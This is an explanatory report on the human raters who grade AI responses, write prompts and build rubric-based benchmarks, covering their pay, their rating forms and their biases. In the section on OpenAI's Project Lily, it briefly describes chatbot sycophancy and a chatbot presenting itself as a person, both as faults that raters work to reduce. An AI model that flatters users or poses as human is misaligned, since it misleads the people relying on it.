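# What human raters do: grading AI responses, writing difficult prompts and testing content rules

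## The workforce behind AI ratings and where its judgments go

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, having learned from a vast body of existing writing which piece tends to come next. This training makes it fluent but does not ensure that its answers are correct, fit the question or follow the company's rules, so developers pay people to read and judge what it writes. These people also write material for models to learn from and look for requests on which the models fail. Employers advertise for annotators, data labelers, evaluators, taskers and AI trainers, but the jobs overlap so much that this report calls all of these workers raters.

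### The tasks

Mercor, a company that recruits raters for AI developers, groups the work into types in a guide for applicants, *How to Become an AI Trainer in 7 Easy Steps*. The table uses those types but adds prompt writing and leaves out data labeling (tagging text by category or sentiment), which Mercor says has given way to tasks that need more judgment.

| Task | What the rater does | A harmless example |
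|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Reads two or more responses to one prompt and picks the better, usually with a reason | Two responses explain how to repot a houseplant; the rater prefers the one that leaves out no steps |
| Scoring | Marks a single response against criteria such as correctness, completeness and tone | The rater checks whether a cover letter uses the experience that the job description asks for |
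| Rewriting | Writes the response the model should have given | The rater turns a rambling note on museum opening hours into two plain sentences |
| Prompt writing | Composes requests for a model to answer, often deliberately hard ones | The rater asks for a week of dinners for one vegetarian and one person with a nut allergy, using a single pan |
| Red teaming | Tries to make the model break its content rules and documents the outcome | The rater asks a shop's chatbot for an invented customer's phone number and notes whether it refuses |

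The cover letter comes from a real job that a rater described to Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry. One project can mix several of these tasks. A rater working on Google's chatbot Gemini told the Guardian in 2025 that she saw a prompt and two sample responses, chose the response that better fitted the guidelines, and marked any violations. Sometimes her job was to stump the model. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom the Guardian article quotes, reposted it in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

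### Four uses for a rater's output

A written answer can become an example for supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer pairs many prompts with answers that a person considers ideal and trains a model to imitate them. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. This account of the project comes from an American magazine feature that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them".

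Comparisons often go to a reward model, a second model that learns from many raters' judgments to predict how a person would rate a response. The chatbot then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce responses that score well. A rater's click therefore affects the chatbot only later, through this training. The process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Google's report on its small open model, *Gemma* (2024), describes collecting pairs of preferences from human raters, training a reward function on them, and then training the model to optimise it.

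Developers also use ratings to measure how good a nearly finished model is before release, and these ratings don't need to be used in training. The Gemma team did this as well. It had human evaluators compare its release candidates with a rival, Mistral 7B Instruct, on about 1,000 prompts that it had set aside. The larger Gemma model had a win rate of 61.2% and the smaller one 45%. The team therefore used human preferences both to train Gemma and to evaluate it, and a rater comparing two responses probably couldn't have told which purpose the rating would serve.

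Raters also write test questions. An expert writes a problem and supplies the answer or a way to grade responses, and the developer can then use the problem to test multiple models. In December 2026, Mercor was offering $80 to $90 an hour for someone to design and review tests of AI models on real mineral exploration data, according to *Geophysics Expert*, a listing on the AI job aggregator AITraining.jobs.

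That advertisement calls the tests "benchmarks", a word with two meanings. Among researchers, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In job descriptions, it can also mean any set standard for a response, so a rater told to "hold responses to the benchmark" may only be applying a company's rule about tone or layout. Once experts have written a test set, a developer can often score new models on it without further human judgment, but a person, or an AI model standing in for one, has to apply a standard for tone to every response.

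### From developer to vendor to rater

Many raters work through a vendor rather than for the company whose model they judge. The developer decides what data it wants and buys it from the vendor, which recruits, tests and pays the raters and assigns their tasks. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as the middlemen between professionals and the AI laboratories. Others work for the developer itself. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes Khaleda Khan, a Canadian reporter who spent six months at xAI training its chatbot Grok.

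Google's contracting chain is the best documented. Google contracts with GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, and some of GlobalLogic's raters come through other staffing firms. Workers told the Guardian that GlobalLogic began the work in 2023 with 25 "super raters" and expanded that group to almost 2,000, most of them in the United States. In the Alphabet Workers Union's 2025 *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, raters demanding better terms put their number at about 1,800, including both super raters and ordinary "generalist raters". After rolling layoffs that year, the Guardian's sources counted roughly 1,500. These figures are workers' estimates from different months, so they may differ slightly.

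The OpenAI operation looks larger. Projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Joseph Cox of the technology news site 404 Media obtained (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). That figure is the size projects can reach, not a headcount. Some of these contractors review other contractors' work and never judge a chatbot themselves. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, for all of its customers.

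Vendors divide raters into generalists and subject experts. Mercor tells applicants that generalists need no background in AI, only clear writing and the ability to follow detailed instructions, while specialist projects go to people who know medicine, law, finance or software. Demand has been moving towards specialists. One reason, according to the feature that 凤凰网 carried, is that a computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work in their fields good. By October 2026, experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

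Labels such as "super rater" and "advanced generalist" describe raters' expertise only loosely. GlobalLogic's super raters include small groups with specialised knowledge, and its early recruits were mostly teachers, along with writers and some people with doctorates in physics. Yet one super rater told the Guardian that he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects of which he had "no knowledge". A writer for The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, joined a programme for "advanced generalists" after a recruiter's message asking for postgraduates.

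### How outsiders know any of this

Much of the detail about this work comes from people whose contracts forbid them to disclose it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that raters at Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, must sign non-disclosure agreements, a standard requirement among such firms. Outlier also conceals its customers' identities with code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics. On the Mercor project with the checklists, managers referred to the customer only as "the client". A rater can therefore describe a task reliably without knowing whose model it was for.

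The samples are small. The Guardian spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers, Cox to three OpenAI contractors and a fourth who had worked for several companies, and the Reuters Institute to four journalists. AlgorithmWatch had a larger sample, with more than 50 long interviews across four continents. The largest American survey cited here, in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, has 160 respondents and 15 interviews. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter or answer a union's questionnaire, so these sources probably make the work look somewhat worse than it is on average. Vendors make it look better than it is; Mercor's guide, for example, is recruitment material. There is little reason to doubt independent accounts where they agree, as they do on what GlobalLogic pays, but the figure of ten thousand contractors comes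 from only one leaked document.

### Pay

GlobalLogic's wages in 2025 started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters, according to workers who spoke to the Guardian. In the raters' own survey, which they attached to their letter, generalists averaged $17.47 and super raters $21.85, with some super raters earning $30. The 160 workers in the union survey reported a median of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Only 30% of them were paid for time spent waiting for tasks. The rater Nieman Lab interviewed made $17 to $20 an hour on most of her Outlier projects.

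Unpaid hours can make the real hourly rate much lower than the stated one. A British doctoral student told AlgorithmWatch that in three months at Outlier he did about 36 hours of work at a starting rate of $15, plus 12 hours of unpaid training, which works out to about $11 an hour. Not every vendor leaves training unpaid. The Spinoff's writer received US$350 for an onboarding that took a working day.

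Advertised rates for experts are far higher. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that in October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The front page of the job board AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, showed a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates on December 5, 2026. The site's pay comparison, *The AI Training Rate Card*, counts only roles open to US residents and shows a median of $90 an hour both for red teaming and for mathematics and science.

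The $15 figure is what a group of workers said they earned, while the $50 figure is what vendors advertise, so the difference does not show that pay rose. Expertise does not explain the whole spread either, and the vendor a rater works through seems to matter about as much. For law, medicine and finance, the rate card lists Surge AI at a median of $300 an hour and a vendor called Volga Partners at $24. A reviewer on Project Lily, an OpenAI project in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, called the work "very rote", though it reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

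### Whether the ratings change the model

Google told the Guardian that ratings from GlobalLogic's raters are one of many aggregated data points for measuring how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". A spokesperson, Shira McNamara, had told TechCrunch nearly the same thing in December 2024, in a report that All Global News reposted.

Taken at face value, the statement means that these ratings are used for measurement. That is plausible and consistent with what the raters describe, since choosing between two responses looks the same to a rater whether the choice is used to train a reward model or to calculate an evaluation score. The rater who compared Gemini's responses told the Guardian, "We had no idea where it was going, how it was being used." But the word "directly" does not exclude indirect effects. If engineers see a poor average for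 tone and change the training to fix it, the ratings have still altered the model.

The statement also covers only ratings, and at least one GlobalLogic worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said that she edited responses for a Google shopping search product and entered information into the model too. Google does use human judgments to train Gemini. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial learning from text, and so does a training-data summary for Gemini from July 2026 (Google, 2026). Google has not disclosed who supplied those preferences, and it scored zero on a Stanford index of openness for explaining how it acquires its data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Outlier may be one supplier, because AlgorithmWatch saw an internal document with Google on the client list, though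 its reporters could only presume that the work concerned Gemini.

The evidence on OpenAI comes from leaked internal documents about the purpose of the ratings, rather than from a public denial like Google's. Citing these documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to improve them, and in particular to make the chatbot less flattering and less inclined to talk as if it were human. This establishes what OpenAI wants from the ratings, but not how it uses them technically. The ratings might train a reward model, show engineers which faults to work on, or both.

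OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. On a help page about consumer data, OpenAI adds that it may send selected content to service providers for "data annotation". Neither page links a particular rating to a particular change in the model. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Meta has been the most direct about training. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company works with contractors "to help improve training data quality".

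## Comparing and scoring AI responses

In a preference comparison, the rater usually fills in a form before choosing the better response. Few companies publish these forms, but the chip company Nvidia has. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 40,000 comparisons, released along with the guidelines for the raters who made them. The example below uses Nvidia's form with an invented prompt.

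### One task from opening to submission

A user has a recipe for a round cake tin 20 cm across but owns only a 25 cm tin. The user asks how much of each ingredient to use and whether the baking time changes.

Response 1 is about 200 words long, with a heading, bold type and a bulleted list. It confidently says that the tin is 25% wider, so the user should multiply all the ingredients by 1.25. It also says that the baking time stays about the same, that a skewer will show when the cake is done, and that the tin needs greasing. Response 2 is two sentences long. It recommends about one and a half times the ingredients, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its width. It doesn't mention the baking time.

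A rater first decides whether to rate the task at all. Nvidia's raters flagged and skipped prompts that contained real people's private details, asked for medical, legal or financial advice, or needed information from after July 2024.

Next the rater works out what the user wants, which here is a cake of the same thickness in the larger tin. Then the rater checks the facts. Nvidia let raters use search engines for this, but not AI tools. This prompt needs only arithmetic. The square of 25/20 is about 1.56, so Response 2 is right, and a cake made with Response 1 would be a fifth too thin. Neither response cites any sources to check.

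The rater then scores each response from 1 to 5 on five Likert scales, ticks boxes for specific faults and explains the helpfulness scores.

| Field | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | 2. Ticked: contains incorrect information | 4. Ticked: misses a specific requirement of the prompt |
| Coherence and clarity | 4. Ticked: contains irrelevant information | 5. Nothing ticked |
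| Language, from simple (1) to complex (5) | 2 | 3 |
| Length, from succinct (1) to verbose (5) | 5 | 2 |
| Overall helpfulness | 2 | 4 |
| Reason for the helpfulness score | The response is slightly helpful. Multiplying every ingredient by 1.25 is wrong, because a tin that is 25% wider has about 56% more area, and the cake would come out too thin. The advice on baking time is sensible. The note on greasing the tin answers a question the user did not ask. | The response is mostly helpful. It multiplies every ingredient by about one and a half, which is right because the area of a round tin grows with the square of its width. The explanation is short and easy to follow. The user also asked whether the baking time changes, and the response does not cover this. |

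Under Nvidia's guidelines, the rater is now meant to base the choice of winner mainly on overall helpfulness, then on correctness and then on clarity, using length and complexity only to break ties. Raters weigh mistakes by the harm they do rather than counting them. In the guidelines' football example, a response that names the right winner of Euro 2024 but the wrong date and city beats one that gets the date and city right but the winner wrong. By the same reasoning, Response 2 wins here, because a missing baking time does less harm than a wrong quantity.

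The rater also has to say by how much it wins. The two helpfulness scores differ by two points, which fits both "better" and "much better" on Nvidia's scale. "Much better" is for cases such as an entirely correct answer against one with a major mistake. Response 2 is incomplete, so "better" is the safer choice. The last field is a justification of 10 to 50 words with a prescribed opening:

> @Response 2 is better than @Response 1 because it scales the recipe by area and reaches the right amount, while @Response 1 scales by width and would give a thin cake. @Response 2 leaves out the baking time, but that matters less.

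The rater submits the form, and two to four other people complete the same task independently.

### OpenAI's and Google's versions

In OpenAI's Project Lily, Cox reported in September 2026, a contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. Writing the summary makes the rater commit to one reading of the request before judging any replies. This is useful because the rater didn't write the prompt and may misread it.

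One of OpenAI's guides defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Warmth can conflict with the project's aims of making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human, so raters have to decide when it goes too far. A rater who always picked the nicest reply would reward the behaviour OpenAI is trying to remove. If the cake had failed, for example, sympathy would count as warm, praise for an obviously bad plan would be sycophantic, and a claim to have ruined the same cake last weekend would present the chatbot as a person.

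The dashboard hides usernames, but it sometimes shows a summary of the user's "memories", which can include what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI says it first runs the conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and let sensitive details through. In its guide, it tells raters to escalate tasks that contain personal information.

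Google's raters at GlobalLogic worked with a mixture of real and synthetic prompts. According to the Guardian article that Casilli reposted, a rater chose whichever of two responses better fitted the guidelines, then judged factuality (whether a response was true) and groundedness (whether it cited accurate sources). A response may state a true fact but link to a page that doesn't support it, and a rater will notice this only by opening the link.

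Google and Nvidia differ in how they handle subjects that raters don't know well. Nvidia removed requests for medical advice before anyone rated them. In December 2024 Google told contractors working on Gemini to stop skipping prompts for lack of expertise, including prompts on healthcare. It told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. This gives Google ratings on more subjects, but some of the correctness scores will come from people who couldn't check the answer.

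### InstructGPT's ranking task

Much of this procedure goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. The contractors judged responses to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and they wrote the other prompts themselves.

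For each prompt, a rater saw four to nine responses, gave each an overall score from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked all the responses from best to worst. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently because a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, although the rater reads each response only once or twice.

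OpenAI wanted InstructGPT's responses to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it ranked these priorities differently in training and evaluation. Raters put helpfulness first when producing training data. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues call "what we really care about". The researchers had not yet worked out when a model should refuse a request, and left that for later work.

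Even in the evaluations, this order had exceptions. A rater could rank a slightly less truthful or harmless response higher if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as therapy or a loan application. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked raters which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. It had earlier asked them to mark responses as "potentially harmful" but stopped because this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

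Raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group that produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices between two responses would agree half the time, so both groups were well above chance, but raters still disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons. The screening test for the training group included agreement with the researchers' own rankings. The separate group took no such test and agreed slightly more, so the screening doesn't seem to have improved consistency much.

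### Why HelpSteer3 reports higher agreement

Nvidia's project was far larger, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and the translation company Translated supplied those for other languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and coding raters needed work experience as software engineers.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for agreement between raters. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The weighted version penalises disagreements more heavily the further apart the ratings are on the scale. Two raters therefore lower kappa far more when each calls a different response "much better" than when each calls a different response "slightly better".

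Nvidia and OpenAI measured agreement with different statistics, and Nvidia also filtered its data, so its high figure doesn't mean that its raters agreed far more than OpenAI's. For each comparison, Nvidia kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and it dropped the whole comparison if those three were still more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues give this filtering as one reason for the high figure.

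Suppose five raters compare two responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), and they answer −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. Nvidia's filtering procedure keeps −2, −2 and −1, averages them and rounds the result to −2. The published record then shows strong agreement that Response 1 is clearly better, although two of the five raters preferred Response 2. This filtering probably removes many careless ratings, but it also removes honest disagreement.

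More expertise does not guarantee more agreement. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers compare AI-written legal work at three intended levels of quality. A lawyer's choice of level matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The lawyers mostly saw different versions of the documents, which would have lowered the figure somewhat.

### What each format records

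A forced choice between two responses records only which one the rater chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces an example from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The person chose the second answer, but the record doesn't show whether they liked the correct name, the caution or the extra detail. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to reward any of the three.

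A forced choice also loses absolute quality. The usual statistical model, called Bradley–Terry, gives each response a hidden score and assumes that only the difference between scores affects the choice. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Response A has a 73% chance of winning whether A and B score 5 and 4 or 1 and 0. Comparisons therefore don't show whether both responses were excellent or both were poor, however many a company collects. Nvidia partly addressed this by letting raters declare that neither response was valid, and it removed a comparison if even one rater did so.

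Graded preferences also record how much better one response is than the other, though the grades depend partly on who is grading. In Nvidia's data, Scale AI's raters mostly judged one response "better" than the other, while the overall preferences from Translated's raters clustered around zero, meaning no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgments, or that Translated's prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. The data don't show which explanation is right, so "better" may not mean the same thing from one vendor as from another.

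OpenAI encouraged ties when two InstructGPT responses seemed about equally good. Nvidia's scale has no zero, and raters who thought two responses were tied had to mark the shorter one as slightly better. Some of the recorded preferences for brevity therefore reflect the rule rather than the raters' opinions, though the rule also helps counter the usual preference for long answers. Ties still occurred when the three ratings that Nvidia kept averaged close to zero. For example, −1, −1 and +1 average about −0.3, which rounds to 0. Nvidia published these cases but didn't train its reward models on them.

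Separate scores for qualities such as correctness and clarity show where a response failed, which an overall score can hide. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers check responses for ten types of error and another group give the same responses a single overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it much less. A company that collects only overall scores may therefore miss much of what its raters could tell it about accuracy.

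But raters find it hard to score each dimension separately. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, so these responses should have scored badly for relevance but no worse than usual for factual accuracy. Raters marked them down for factual accuracy too, apparently because they had decided that the response was bad and then found faults to match. The order of the questions also matters, because people who had just checked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. Nvidia's form asks for the dimensions before the preference, which probably helps raters base their preference on those dimensions.

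Of these formats, only a written reason can record why a response won. Wang and colleagues searched Nvidia's justifications for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4% of them (62.4% for science prompts), words about clarity and structure in 49.5%, and words about length or detail in 31.2%. The figure for length or detail is high for a quality that the guidelines treat as a tie-breaker, although "detailed" may only mean that a response left nothing out.

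Short justifications leave out a lot of this information. Nvidia limited them to one or two sentences, and they averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in its previous dataset, which had no such limit. People also don't always know what swayed them. A rater who trusted a response because it sounded confident will probably write that it was accurate.

### Length, confidence and formatting

In the cake example, the wrong response was also longer, more confident and more heavily formatted. Each of these traits can lead raters to favor a response even when its content is no better, and the evidence is strongest for confidence.

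Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence directly by giving models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. They asked crowdworkers to look for factual errors in the responses, using Wikipedia or Google where necessary, and then checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out responses where the model refused to answer.

| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
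|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. They caught more than half as many errors as the researchers did when the tone was cautious, but less than a tenth as many when it was assertive (2.2% compared with 24.6%). The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers checked only 300 responses for factual errors, across five writing styles, and knew what they were testing. Still, the gap for assertive responses is too large for a small sample to explain.

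The effect of length is harder to test because a longer answer may also be better. In Yang and colleagues' study, the document with the higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. Lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time, which could reflect its quality, its length or both.

Yang and colleagues kept the "excellent" documents and had the model rewrite the weaker ones until they were longer, to separate the two. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 11 to 41 points, but well above zero.

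Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate the contribution of length. Let L be the advantage from being longer and Q the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points. Before the change, the excellent document wins 50 + Q + L percent of the time, and afterwards it wins 50 + Q − L percent. The two observed win rates give L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length.

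The two thirds may not all be bias, because the rewritten documents may also have gained useful analysis, whereas in the model rewriting changes only their length. The lawyers also didn't favour the better document more strongly when the difference in length was greater, perhaps because they noticed which document was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was.

Experiments on ordinary users suggest that at least some of the effect is misplaced trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with a model's help. When the model gave an explanation without sources, participants were right 78.2% of the time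 if the model was right and 17.2% of the time if it was wrong. Without an explanation, they did worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong, so the explanation made them follow the model more in both cases. Raters have more reason than users to check an answer, but they can make the same mistake.

The evidence on formatting comes from a large set of votes, not an experiment. Visitors to Compar:IA, a French government website, compare responses from two anonymous models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 of these votes, adjusting for which models had written the responses. Responses with one standard deviation more bold type had 27% higher odds of winning, or 19% higher after adjustment for headings, lists, emoji and code blocks. Further adjustment for length and language, in a slightly smaller set of votes, reduced the figure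 to 11%. At that level, the response with more bold type would win about 53% of otherwise even contests.

The same adjustment cut the apparent advantage of lists from 17% to a statistically insignificant 2%. Much of the apparent preference for lists is probably a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds of winning a vote, a larger increase than for bold type. These results don't prove that bold type causes people to vote for a response, since models may use more of it in well-organised answers. But the adjustment can matter a great deal to a developer. When Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for formatting alone, one of Mistral's large models fell from 3rd place to 24th out of 116.

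Accuracy still matters more than presentation, at least when the errors are bad. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), judged accuracy had the largest effect on which response people chose, but most of that effect came from differences at the low end of the scale. With style and model held equal, a typical user who didn't reject both responses chose one with a perfect accuracy score over one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. Presentation can therefore affect the choice most when both responses are fairly good, and raters will see more such pairs as models improve.

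## Grading answers against rubrics and benchmark questions

To find out whether a response is good enough, someone has to set a standard in advance and grade each response against it separately, because preference comparisons don't record how good a response is in absolute terms. People can then take the same test as the models. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They scored about 37% on average, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

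The standard for grading an answer can be a reference answer, a list of criteria or a piece of professional work. A reference answer works best when a question has only one right answer, as in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a program to find the letter each model had chosen, and used an AI model to read the response only when the program failed.

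Free-text answers are harder to match to a reference answer. One medical question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. One response might reach 150 by luck, while another might apply the formula correctly but not reduce the dose. A rater with only the reference answer has to decide how much credit each deserves. The rubric for this question sets the credit in advance, with 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial.

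Some work is too varied to grade against a list of criteria. If the product is a slide deck or an edited video, graders can compare it with what a professional made from the same request. This is still a preference comparison, but graders compare every model's output with the same professional's work.

### Writing and scoring a rubric

Suppose an archivist writing a rubric starts with a realistic request: someone has found a box of letters their grandmother wrote in the 1940s, some of them torn, and wants to know how to preserve them.

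Next the archivist works out what a good answer would contain and splits it into criteria that a rater can mark yes or no. "Recommends acid-free folders or boxes" is much clearer than "gives good storage advice", because two raters could reasonably disagree about what counts as good. Each criterion should also cover only one thing. If one read "recommends acid-free folders and making copies", a rater would have no correct mark for a response that recommended only one of these. Gunjal and colleagues add that a rater should be able to check each criterion without specialist knowledge, since whoever applies a rubric often knows less than the expert who wrote it.

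The archivist then decides how many points each criterion is worth and adds penalties for serious mistakes. For example, a response that recommends household sticky tape loses 4 points because the tape stains paper as it ages.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends acid-free folders or boxes | +5 | Yes | No |
| Suggests scanning or photographing the letters | +3 | No | Yes |
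| Gives the steps in the order to do them | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends mending tears with household sticky tape | −4 | Yes | No |

The score is the total points divided by 10, the most that a response can earn:

Response A: (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.30

Response B: (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.50

Finally, other experts review the rubric for criteria that are wrong, ambiguous or missing, and they may dispute the points. Suppose a reviewer thinks the 4-point penalty for sticky tape is too harsh because a conservator can often remove the tape, and the archivist lowers it to 1. Response A now scores (5 + 2 − 1) / 10 = 0.60 and beats Response B, which still has 0.50. Response A wins whenever the penalty is below 2, so the ranking depends partly on how serious the experts consider this mistake.

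Scores also depend on the formula. Gunjal and colleagues replace each penalty with points for avoiding the error. In the archivist's rubric, "does not recommend sticky tape" would then be worth +4 and the maximum would be 14. Response A would score 7/14 = 0.50 and Response B 9/14 = 0.64. The change never affects the order of responses to the same prompt, because it adds 4 points to every total and divides them all by the same larger number. But a blank page would score 4/14 = 0.29 instead of 0, so scores from the two formulas aren't comparable.

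### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

Most of the conversations are synthetic. *Medmarks* (2026), which includes HealthBench in a larger set of medical tests, reports that a language model generated them from material physicians had listed. After the conversations were filtered for relevance, realism and consistency, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one. Together the rubrics have 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound. The criteria fall into five groups: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context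 and following instructions.

Doctors wrote the criteria, but an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether each response meets them. The Decoder reported that, in OpenAI's comparison, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with each other. This is a reasonable test, but a judge can pass it and still make many mistakes if doctors often disagree. If the judge consistently preferred the way OpenAI's own models write, that bias would not average out over tens of thousands of criteria, as random mistakes mostly would. Outsiders can check the judge themselves using a separate task in UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a public version of the benchmark.

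There are two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that the best models of the time handled badly. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 predefined criteria on critical behaviour, such as sending someone to emergency care. A criterion applies to a conversation only if a majority of the physicians who reviewed it agreed that it should, according to AiNews. OpenAI published these scores with GPT-5:

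| Version | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 32.0% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| Hard | 0.0% | 31.6% | 46.2% |
| Consensus | 88.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% |

Some of GPT-4o's answers may have been useful despite its score of zero, since penalties can cancel the points a response earns. The averages also don't show how much a model's answers vary. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance fell by a third in the worst case and models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. A patient gets one answer, not an average of several, so the worst case probably matters more here than in most benchmarks.

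OpenAI has since added *HealthBench Professional*, in which physicians write the conversations themselves, using a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Three or more physicians write and settle each rubric over three phases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 63.4% for the new model, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI chose the examples partly because its models found them difficult, so this score probably understates how well GPT-6 Astra handles doctors' ordinary questions.

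### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses professionals' work as the standard. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the occupations that account for the most pay among those people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. A professional needs about seven hours to complete a task. Experts reviewed each task five times on average.

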